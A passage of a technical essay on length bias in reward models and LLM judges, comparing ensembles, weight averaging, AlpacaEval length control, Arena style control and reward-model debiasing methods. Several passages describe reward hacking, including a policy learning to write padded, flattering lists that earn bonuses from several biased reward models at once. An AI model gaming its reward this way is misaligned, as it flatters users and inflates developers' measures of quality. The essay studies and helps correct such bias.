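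The paper compares weight averaging with research on invariance, which looks for features that predict the label under all conditions. The comparison holds only to the extent that the training runs differ in the relevant way. All the reward models learned from the same pairs, so a preference for length could appear in every run and still fail on new answers. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on summary length, the average probably will too, and they suggest regularization based on invariance or retraining the last layer as possible remedies.

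They also propose averaging DPO models, which would average their implicit rewards too. Because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens, a shared shift could outweigh the models' individual errors in long answers. Suppose training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01 in each of four models, and each model also has an independent error of typical size 0.02 on each token. Over 200 extra tokens, the shared shift adds up to 2, while the independent errors partly cancel and add up to about 0.28. Averaging the four models reduces the independent error to about 0.14 but leaves the shared shift at 2.

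### When the models rely on different features

Averaging can reduce the harm from spurious features if the models rely on different ones. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, illustrate this with a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In its training pictures, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. A brown dog on grass then fools two models in different ways:

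| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both models are wrong, but their average is right, because they agree about the shape and disagree about everything else.

Their theory quantifies the effect. In one example, two models each use two reliable features and three spurious ones, with no feature in common, and each spurious feature takes a random value in the test data with probability p. Each model's error rate is then p³/9, and the combined model's is 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729. At p = 0.9, combining the models lowers the error rate from 8.1% to 2.7%. Under the general formula, combining two models that use exactly the same features leaves accuracy unchanged.

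To test this, Lin and colleagues trained two networks on digits accompanied by 32 colour patches. In the training data, each patch predicted the digit perfectly. With p = 0.7 in the test data, the networks had accuracies of 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs raised accuracy to 78.6%. At p = 0.9, averaging raised accuracy only from about 26% to 29%. With a single colour feature, combining the networks brought little gain because both had learned that feature.

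Interpolation can benefit from the same effect. CLIP, a pretrained image model, averaged 58.1% on five altered versions of ImageNet, and a version fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs averaged 53.8%. A blend of the two averaged 63.0%. The blends of SFT and aligned language models did not outperform both originals. One possible reason is that preference training changes a language model too little for the SFT and aligned models to make very different mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that preference training changed Zephyr's weights about 28 times less than SFT did.

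Suppose one reward model overrates length, another overrates lists, and a third overrates agreement with the user. Each bias counts for only a third in their average, so a padded answer without a list or flattery gets a small bonus. But a language model in training can learn to write long, flattering lists and earn all three bonuses. Lin and colleagues' spurious features change at random, whereas reinforcement learning searches for answers that the reward model overrates. Diverse biases therefore offer less protection in RLHF than in image tests.

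Length is also the bias that reward models are most likely to share, because it is easy to learn. In Lin and colleagues' theory, averaging two models' weights gives a shared feature four times the influence of a feature that only one model learned, while averaging their outputs gives it twice the influence.

An average also leans towards whichever model gives the more extreme scores. On one of the altered ImageNet sets, the fine-tuned CLIP model was right 37% of the time but had an average confidence of over 70%, so its errors carried too much weight in the blend. Training it with methods that discourage overconfidence raised the blend's average accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%. Reward models may have a similar problem. Singhal and colleagues found that large score gaps usually favoured the longer answer, so a strongly length-biased reward model could dominate an average. Developers can check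 for this by comparing the spread of the models' scores before combining them.

### Errors that ensembles and annotators have in common

Weight averaging works only if the models share their pretraining, while an ensemble that averages scores can include models with different architectures or pretraining. This restriction matters because Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that reward models with different pretraining seeds, which set the random choices made in training, make better ensembles than models that differ only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both kinds of ensemble outperformed single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several answers.

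Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues describe several kinds that persisted because all the reward models made similar errors. Changing the pretraining seed makes the models differ in more ways, but they still learn from the same preference pairs and so share any skew in them.

An ensemble can also use disagreement between its members as a warning, for example by lowering the reward when their scores differ widely. This helps with strange answers that the models score inconsistently, but not with a length bias they share. If four reward models give bonuses of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 points for padding, they hardly disagree, so the penalty is small. Their agreement could even give a developer unwarranted confidence in the bonus.

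Researchers have since looked for ways to combine reward models with less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one large network and differ only in their final layers, and ensembles whose members each have a small LoRA correction. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better. This fits the account of shared and individual errors, since models that differ only in their final layers have less room to make different errors.

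The limit also applies to human annotators. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) studied when the judgements of several annotators can be used to recover the factors that make answers good. In their model, an annotator's score depends on a subset of an answer's hidden factors. If one annotator uses factors 1 to 4 and another uses factors 3 to 5, they share factors 3 and 4.

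An algorithm can provably recover the factors that all annotators share if their judgements vary enough. These shared factors are the legitimate ones if every annotator uses all the legitimate factors and no spurious factor influences every annotator. When every annotator favours length, nothing in the data distinguishes length from a legitimate factor. Adding more annotators who favour length doesn't solve this, just as averaging more models with the same bias doesn't remove the bias.

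Their result suggests looking for annotators or datasets with different length biases. In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues likewise propose combining reward models trained on the labels of different groups of people. For example, if one reward model adds 0.008 points per token, another subtracts 0.002, and the scores combine linearly, then weighting them 20% and 80% leaves no net preference for length. An equal average would still add 0.003 points per token. A developer would therefore have to measure the biases and choose weights that cancel them. Giving the length-favouring model only 20% of the weight would also discard much of what it had learned about quality.

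### Subtracting a length direction

Subtracting one model from another removes what they share, whereas averaging preserves it. This offers a way to isolate length. Suppose that two runs differ only in that one of them also learned a preference for length, which changed its weights by d:

Δθ_a − Δθ_b = (s + d + e_a) − (s + e_b) = d + (e_a − e_b)

The shared learning s cancels, leaving the length direction d and noise. The noise is typically √2 · σ in size, larger than the noise in either run. If a developer averages four runs of each kind before subtracting, the noise falls to about 0.71σ while d stays the same. The developer could then subtract a multiple of d from a model that writes too much.

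The difficulty is making two sets of runs that differ only in length preference. One could rewrite the answers in a preference dataset, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, to make two versions with the same prompts and nearly the same content. The chosen answers would be longer in one version and the rejected answers in the other. Subtracting the weights trained on one version from those trained on the other would cancel what the versions share, and the difference would contain the length preference twice because the two versions push it in opposite directions.

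After 20% of the steps, the sorted and random-order ExPO runs produce answers of very different average lengths (748 and 294 tokens), but these runs are less suitable because they also trained on largely different pairs.

A test of the length direction also needs a third model. Subtracting the whole difference from the sorted model simply gives back the random-order model:

θ_sorted − (θ_sorted − θ_random) = θ_random

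Shorter answers after that subtraction would not be evidence that the difference d represents length in general. A better test would subtract d from a wordy model trained on other data, then measure answer length and accuracy on some tasks that need short answers and others that need long ones. Starting from the random-order model would be less informative because its answers were already too short to earn the highest rewards. Shortening them further could lower the reward even if d contained only length.

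Even a well-isolated direction may have side effects, like the extra wrong answers that Zheng and colleagues at Meta got from their code models. With length, the model would probably also cut text that a reader needs, such as a step in a proof or a safety instruction.

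## How length-biased judges distort the measured gains

A preference for length can inflate ExPO's measured gains both when α is chosen and when the final answers are judged. The reward model may select an α mainly because it makes answers longer. If the language model judge also favours length, its scores will seem to confirm the reward model's.

Suppose α = 0.3 and α = 0.5 produce equally useful answers, but those at 0.5 are 100 tokens longer. A reward model that adds 0.002 points per token will score the longer answers 0.2 points higher, so the search will select α = 0.5. A judge with a similar bias will then report a larger improvement than it would have at α = 0.3.

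The reward model used to select α tended to give higher scores to models with longer answers. Zheng and colleagues list the average answer length and reward for eight extrapolated models trained on random-order data, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.93. The model with the shortest answers averaged 362 tokens and had an average reward of 5.06, while the one with the longest averaged 603 tokens and scored 6.25. The longer answers may also have been better. Reward did not always rise with length, since two extrapolated models trained on the length-sorted pairs averaged 810 and 875 tokens but scored only 4.69 and 5.11.

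Other reward models show a similar pattern. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) scored three sets of GPT-4 answers with ten widely used reward models. GPT-4 was told to be concise for one set and detailed for another, and was given neither instruction for the third. All ten models gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. One of the ten, FsfairX, was also one of the two reward models that Zheng and colleagues used to test blends of SFT and aligned models.

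### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and for each prompt it gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

A single instruction can greatly change a model's raw win rate. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary answers 64.3% of the time when asked to give as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise.

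To correct for this, they model the judge's preference on prompt x as

P(model's answer preferred) = σ( a + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + c · d_x )

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The last term adjusts for the prompt, where d_x describes how difficult the prompt is for the baseline and c how strongly that affects the comparison. The calculation has three steps:

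1. Estimate d_x for every prompt from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those values fixed and fit a, φ and c to the judge's preferences for one model.
3. Set ΔL to zero, which removes the length term, and average σ(a + c · d_x) over the prompts.

The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if each were as long as the baseline's. For example, if a = −0.4, φ = 0.8 and d_x = 0 for the prompt, the formula predicts that a model answer longer by one standard deviation has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%. An answer longer by two standard deviations has only a 59% chance, because the tanh function flattens the effect of larger length differences.

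With length control, GPT-4 Turbo's win rates under the concise and detailed instructions were 41.9% and 51.6%, a far narrower range than before. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. The comparison covered 38 models and had a p-value of 0.07, so it is only moderate evidence of an improvement. Arena voters may favour long answers themselves, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the corrected score is free of length bias.

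### What the correction assumes

The regression assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt, although extra text may help in an essay and be useless in an answer that only needs a date. It is also fitted only to the lengths that the model happened to write. If a model writes short answers mainly to questions it can't answer well, the regression may wrongly attribute its losses on those questions to length.

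Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit this. They cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the regression attributed the losses to length and gave a corrected win rate of 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

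That penalty could also leave some length bias uncorrected. If nearly all of a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's, tanh(ΔL/s) is close to 1 on nearly every prompt. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can hardly distinguish it from the model's general advantage a. Because the penalty discourages a large φ, the fit will tend to attribute the advantage to a, and removing the length term will correct too little.

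The method also assumes that one wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. Setting ΔL to zero removes every advantage that the regression attributes to length, including any that came from useful information. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English.

### Raw and length-controlled gains from ExPO

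In the controlled experiments, length control reduced ExPO's gains at every stage of training. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 results. Zheng and colleagues appear to have calculated the gains before rounding, so some differ by 0.1 from what the rounded rates would give.

| Share of steps | Raw rate before ExPO | Raw rate after | Raw gain (points) | Length-controlled gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
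| 10% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 12.0 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 8.6% | 22.7% | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 12.1% | 17.7% | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 14.7% | 18.0% | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The choice of score changes which models beat the fully trained one. By the raw rate, all three partly trained models overtook it after extrapolation. Their reward-model scores on AlpacaEval's prompts were also higher, between 6.57 and 6.95 compared with 6.16. By the length-controlled rates given earlier, only the 20% model overtook it, and its lead was 4 points instead of 8. The experiment's central claim therefore still holds after length control, but the 10% and 40% models show that a reward model and an uncorrected judge can both produce a ranking that length control reverses.

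The twelve released models show the same reduction:

| Model | Raw rate before ExPO | Raw gain (points) | Length-controlled rate before ExPO | Length-controlled gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 6.7% | 3.8 | 10.0% | 3.6 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2% | 0.9 | 13.2% | 0.8 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5% | 3.0 | 10.2% | 1.5 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 11.2% | 4.3 | 15.5% | 2.1 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4% | 7.6 | 21.2% | 4.5 |
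| Snorkel 7B | 24.7% | 4.1 | 24.0% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 29.2% | 3.5 | 36.0% | 1.8 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 15.0% | 3.2 | 18.3% | 1.2 |
| Starling 7B beta | 26.6% | 3.0 | 25.8% | 0.7 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 3.8% | 1.5 | 4.0% | 0.3 |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% | 7.6 | 18.3% | 4.4 |
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% | 10.1 | 24.9% | 2.4 |

The length-controlled gain is smaller than the raw gain for every model, averaging 2.1 points compared with 4.4. All twelve length-controlled gains are still positive, which would be unlikely if ExPO had no effect on this score. Individual gains below 1 point are weak evidence, because a win rate near 25% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points if each comparison is a win or loss. Using the same prompts before and after ExPO should reduce the error in the difference, but probably not enough to make a gain of 0.3 points convincing.

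Zheng and colleagues also tested the models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers to multi-turn questions from 1 to 10. All twelve improved, by 0.02 to 0.37 points. These gains add less independent support than a different kind of test would, because GPT-4 is again the judge and may again favour longer answers.

### Why the gap doesn't measure length's contribution exactly

InternLM2 20B gained 10.1 points in raw win rate but 2.4 in length-controlled win rate, and the 7.7-point difference is the change in the length correction. The correction lowered the model's win rate by 11.2 points before ExPO and by 19.0 points afterwards. For Tulu 2 70B, it raised the win rate by 5.8 points before and 2.7 points after. In both cases, length helped the model more after extrapolation. But the regression estimates φ separately for each model, so the correction can change because the answers got longer,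 because the estimated effect of length changed, or both. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that length caused 7.7 points of InternLM2 20B's gain and ability the other 2.4.

Equal improvements also don't raise win rates by equal amounts. An improvement of 0.3 in log-odds, the scale inside σ, raises a 50% win rate to 57% but a 10% win rate only to 13%. Raw and length-controlled win rates start from different levels, so a gain of the same number of points can represent different improvements. InternLM2 20B's length-controlled gain is 24% of its raw gain in points but about 29% in log-odds. For Tulu 2 70B, the share is 59% in points and 51% in log-odds.

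Length control also came only at the end. The search selected α by uncorrected reward, so another value might have given ExPO shorter answers and a larger length-controlled gain than the table shows.

### Whether longer answers deserve to win

Because longer answers are sometimes better, length control may discard real improvement. Hu and colleagues offer a way to examine this by dividing the quality a judge sees in an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy. It tends to rise with length.

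One experiment showed that length alone did not determine the judge's preferences. It compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers GPT-4 wrote under different instructions. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and it lowered the win rate below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. But the judge preferred detailed answers without such flaws to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones.

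The judge's preference for more information still had a limit. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer the AlpacaEval questions within five word ranges, then compared the results with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Requested length (words) | Average length (words) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
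| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The split into desirability and information mass explains what the judge prefers, but not whether the judge is right. Hu and colleagues define quality by the judge's preferences, so a judge that overvalues detail will count that detail as quality. Entropy doesn't measure whether the information is true or useful to the person asking. In one example, a user asked whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer several hundred words long, while people preferred a much shorter one.

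### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues also built a test called AdapAlpaca, which uses the five sets of answers as references. It compares a model's answer with the reference from the same word range, such as 400 to 600 words for a 500-word answer. Unlike length control, AdapAlpaca doesn't require a regression to predict how the judge would have reacted to answers of a different length.

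DPO improved the Tulu 2 models on both AlpacaEval and AdapAlpaca, but the gains were smaller on AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference of similar length. The 7B model gained 4.73 points on AlpacaEval and 3.20 on AdapAlpaca, while its average answer grew from 204 words to 283. The 13B model gained 6.47 and 5.10 points, and the 70B model 8.33 and 6.96. Between 68% and 84% of the AlpacaEval gain therefore remained when lengths were matched.

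Those shares are probably somewhat too high, because each range is 200 words wide. Answers of 204 and 283 words are compared with the same reference answer, so the longer one can still score higher because of its extra 79 words. Narrower ranges would correct more of the length advantage but would require many more reference answers.

ExPO started from the same DPO-trained Tulu 2 models, and 49% to 59% of its raw gains remained after length control. Extrapolation may have relied more on length than the original DPO training did, but the comparison is only suggestive because AdapAlpaca and the regression correct for length in different ways. Running AdapAlpaca on the extrapolated models would settle the question.

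Hu and colleagues also asked 25 tech workers to compare answers, with five assigned to each part of the data, and used their votes to criticize the length-controlled win rate. The table gives win rates for three sets of GPT-4 answers. The instructions for the "quality enhanced" set asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| GPT-4's answers | Human votes, ordinary references | Length-controlled rate | Human votes, AdapAlpaca | GPT-4 judge, AdapAlpaca |
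|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues point out that the length-controlled rates differ from the votes on ordinary references by 7 to 24 points. I don't think this comparison is entirely fair, because the correction is meant to predict preferences at equal length, and the ordinary references often differed in length from the answers. The votes in AdapAlpaca are a better test because the lengths were similar. The length-controlled rate is within 2 points of those votes for the detailed answers and within 6 for the concise ones, but almost 10 points too low for the quality-enhanced answers. For that set, the correction seems to have removed some improvement that people still recognized.

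The votes partly support the defence of longer answers. People preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones 62% of the time and disliked concise answers even more than the GPT-4 judge did. So a raw gain that comes from length may still benefit some users.

However, a developer can get longer answers without changing the weights. In Dubois and colleagues' experiments, asking six models for as much detail as possible raised their raw win rates by an average of 6.8 points and their length-controlled rates by 2.2. ExPO raised these rates by an average of 4.4 and 2.1 points across the twelve released models. The two groups contain different models, so these averages don't show that an instruction works as well as ExPO, but a fair test of ExPO should include the original aligned model with an instruction to give more detail.

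### Style control on public leaderboards

Public leaderboards face the same problem when people are the judges. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with Bradley–Terry scores. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added style features to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ( b_A − b_B + k₁z₁ + k₂z₂ + … )

Each b is a model's score, each z measures a difference in style between the two answers, and each k is the effect of that difference on votes. For length, z is a normalized version of (L_A − L_B)/(L_A + L_B). Before normalization, answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02. The other features are counts of headers, lists and bold text.

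Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. With all four controls, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Formatting seems to have mattered more than length for Claude 3 Opus, which rose to 14th with a control for length alone and to 8th with controls for formatting alone.

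LMSYS cautions that this analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effects of everything that accompanies it. An answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and more accurate, and the regression may attribute some of the effect of accuracy to length. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly.

Style control still changed the top rankings in 2025. On a copy of the leaderboard from early that year on Hugging Face, a preview of xAI's Grok 3 tied for first without style control but ranked third with it. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena-Hard-Auto, which uses a model as its judge, also has a style-controlled leaderboard, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

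The right correction can depend on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, so it made scores without style control the default for its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

Arena has had to correct for other biases. Chen, Chiang and colleagues introduced a control for emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases in a new kind of vote, collected mid-conversation. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

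These choices matter because the top models' scores are close. In Arena's 2026 chart of the best text models at each price, Claude Fable 5 scores 1506, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1505 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 1493. On the usual Elo scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, LMSYS's 2024 length coefficient corresponds to about 43 points per unit of normalized length difference. Voters and models have changed since then, but even a third of that effect would exceed the 13-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

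## Removing length from reward models and their training data

Length control and style control correct scores after judging. A reward model has to be corrected earlier, before a language model trains on its scores or on the labels it assigns. Developers can change how the reward model trains, change its preference pairs, or adjust its scores after training. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the pairs by length, with mixed results. Later methods are designed to keep more of what the model has learned about quality.

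### Giving length its own model or its own score

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used a product of experts, which trains two reward models together on the same preference pairs. The main expert had 7 billion parameters. The bias-only expert had 560 million and a higher learning rate, both of which should favour simple patterns such as length. The study also added random noise to the bias-only expert's input, which obscures the text's meaning but not its length.

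A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities, which is the same as adding their score gaps:

P(chosen answer preferred) = σ(Δ_main + Δ_bias)

Each Δ is the score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. If the longer answer won and the bias-only expert already scores it much higher, the loss is small and the main expert learns little from the pair. R-DPO's penalty reduces the weight of such pairs in the same way, but the developer sets the strength of the length effect in R-DPO, while the bias-only expert learns it here. After training, Shen and colleagues discarded the bias-only expert and ran PPO against the main expert alone.

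PPO with an ordinary reward model made the answers of a model fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data 34% longer. With the product of experts, it made them 14% longer, and human evaluators preferred these answers 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one built on LLaMA.

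The method's weakness is that nothing forces the bias-only expert to learn only length. When Shen and colleagues increased its size from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, its accuracy rose from 56.4% to 66.7%. In a closely related dataset, always picking the longer answer is right 58% of the time, so the larger version must have learned something about content. The main expert then gets less training signal for whatever the bias-only expert has learned correctly.

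ODIN, a 2024 method, uses one reward model with two output layers, or heads. One head scores length and the other scores quality, so developers can use the quality score alone. According to *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), ODIN measures the relation between length and reward with the Pearson correlation, which captures only straight-line relations. If answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0, the correlation is zero, although length completely determines the score.

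### Fitting the shape of the bias

Zhao and colleagues' own method, FiMi-RM, learns the shape of the length effect before removing it. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. A small second network f then receives only the length of an answer and learns to predict its reward, by maximizing

|ρ(r, f(length))|

where ρ is the Pearson correlation within a batch. The correlation is still a straight-line measure, but f can bend, so it can follow a curve that ODIN would miss. Finally, the reward model trains on

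L = L_BT + |ρ(r, f(length))|

where L_BT is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The added term pushes the rewards away from anything that length alone could predict. The two networks take turns, eight steps each, because the curve changes as the reward model does. Batches held only 16 pairs, so each estimate of the correlation was noisy.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in places fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token that is right for short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

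Zhao and colleagues tested reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, using dialogues from Anthropic. They report accuracy separately for pairs in which the chosen answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter:

| Reward model | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Qwen, overall | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen | Gemma, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 66.4% |
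| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 67.8% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.3% |

By overall accuracy, FiMi-RM is the worst of the four on Qwen and no better than a fixed penalty on Gemma. But overall accuracy is a poor test of a length repair. The chosen answer is longer in 58% of the test pairs, so

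overall accuracy ≈ 0.58 × (accuracy when longer chosen) + 0.42 × (accuracy when shorter chosen)

A model that always picks the longer answer scores 100% on pairs where the longer answer was chosen, 0% on pairs where the shorter one was chosen, and 58% overall. Because the first kind of pair is more common, a gain of 0.72 points there offsets a one-point loss on the second kind, so overall accuracy can rise while the length bias gets worse.

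The 58% also describes only the dataset, not the answers that a language model writes during reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the shorter-chosen pairs gives a better idea of how the reward model will treat padded answers. If both kinds of pair count equally, FiMi-RM has the highest average on both base models. Its average rises from 68.8% to 69.7% on Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% on Gemma.

A model can be equally accurate on the two kinds of pair and still be poor, since random guessing would also give equal accuracy. A gap doesn't prove bias either, because longer-chosen pairs may be easier, for instance when the short rejected answer broke off too early. The test labels can also reflect the annotators' preference for length, in which case some of the accuracy that FiMi-RM lost came from agreeing with bad labels.

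Language models were also trained with DPO on 8,000 preference pairs, with the human labels replaced by each reward model's choices. Using FiMi-RM's labels instead of the ordinary reward model's shortened Qwen's average answer from 254 tokens to 174 and raised its length-controlled win rate against the SFT model from 58.6% to 62.2%. Gemma's average answer fell from 267 tokens to 189, and its win rate rose from 57.4% to 59.5%.

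The method aims for zero correlation between reward and length. Zhao and colleagues doubt that this is always the right target, since some prompts ask for detail. Because f receives only the length, it can't distinguish an essay that should be long from a padded reply to a simple question.

### Guarantees from representation learning

Ng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can recover everything in an answer that is unrelated to a known spurious feature. This theorem is more relevant to length than their result for several annotators, because developers can measure length.

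The theorem assumes that hidden factors generate each text, and that the text determines those factors exactly. The factors are divided into Z_S, which varies with S, and Z_C, which is independent of S. The theorem also assumes that any event that depends on Z_S has a different probability for at least two values of S. Under these assumptions, if a model reproduces the joint distribution of texts and S, its estimate of Z_C contains all the information in the true Z_C and none from Z_S.

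The proof is by contradiction. The estimated factors must have the same distribution at every value of S. If they contained something from Z_S, the probability of some event defined by them would change with S, violating this requirement. A reward model that receives only these factors therefore has no information about S that it could use.

The definition of Z_C is a serious restriction for length, because the amount of useful detail varies with length and therefore belongs to Z_S. A reward model trained only on Z_C would lose that information. The theorem guarantees that Z_C contains no length information, but not that it keeps everything valuable. Exact recovery also requires matching the true distribution, which a finite dataset and an imperfect optimizer only approximate. On synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions, the recovered and true factors predicted each other with an average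 R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

The theorem for several annotators also assumes that each annotator's reward is a linear function of the hidden factors, and that both the factors and the annotators' weights vary enough to span every dimension. The experiments did not test this version of the theorem.

They did compare the version with a known feature to causal reward modelling (CRM), another method from 2025, which adds a penalty that discourages the reward model from relying on the spurious feature. None of these tests involved length. In one, the researchers inserted "Yes, you are right." into training answers so that the phrase usually appeared in the correct one, then changed how often this happened in the test data. In another, product reviews that mentioned colour were always positive during training and those that mentioned size were always negative. The table gives the lowest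 accuracy across all test conditions.

| Reward model | Agreement | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CRM | 54% | 34% |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

In the second test, CRM helped only slightly and did worse than random scores. Ng and colleagues' method did much better, but both features were artificial and easy to label. Length would be harder, because it's tied to content in ways that an inserted phrase is not.

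### Adding pairs that differ only in style

Developers can also change the reward model's training data and leave its architecture and loss alone. Crome (2025) adds synthetic counterfactual pairs, which are answers rewritten to differ in a controlled way. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) notes that such augmentation doesn't require developers to name the spurious feature in advance, but that the Crome paper did not test the method on RM-Bench, the benchmark designed to expose length and format bias.

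A simple case shows how added pairs can weaken a length preference. Suppose an answer and a padded copy are equally good, and the data record a tie. The loss for a tie is the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

L_tie = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest at Δ = 0, so a tie pulls the scores of the two versions together. If longer answers win 60% of the original pairs, a reward model that uses only length learns a gap of 0.41. Adding one tie per original pair, with the same difference in length, lowers the effective win rate to 55% and the gap to 0.20. A model that also uses content can reduce the gap further, because it can fit the original wins with features that are the same in both versions of a tie.

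Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Moya and colleagues that training on ties reduces reliance on spurious features without harming the learning of legitimate ones. The proof applies to a log-linear model, which is far simpler than a neural network. In practice, the method depends on rewriting that changes only the length of a response. If the longer version also adds a useful fact, labeling the pair a tie teaches the reward model to ignore that fact.

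### Reweighting pairs by their measured effect

Wang and colleagues keep the existing pairs but weight them differently. They call the method patterning and use RM-Bench to define the bias. For each prompt, RM-Bench has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the incorrect answer does in the Hard split, and the styles match in the Normal split. A model that favours length and formatting does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

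The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones.
3. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies together with the loss on each RM-Bench split across these samples.
4. Calculate the weights for the pairs that should raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard.
5. Train a new reward model on the reweighted pairs.

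The quantity in step 3 is the pair's susceptibility:

χ_j = −Cov(φ, ℓ_j − L)

Here φ is the loss on a split, ℓ_j the loss on pair j, and L the average training loss. If the sampled models that do well on pair j also tend to do well on Hard, then χ_j for Hard is negative, and giving the pair more weight should improve Hard. Step 4 turns the susceptibilities into weights:

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ⁺dμ)_j

where dμ is the desired change in the losses, χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, and α sets the strength. For Easy, Normal and Hard the main target was (2, −1, −2). About 5% of the 74,508 pairs received a negative weight, and for those the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

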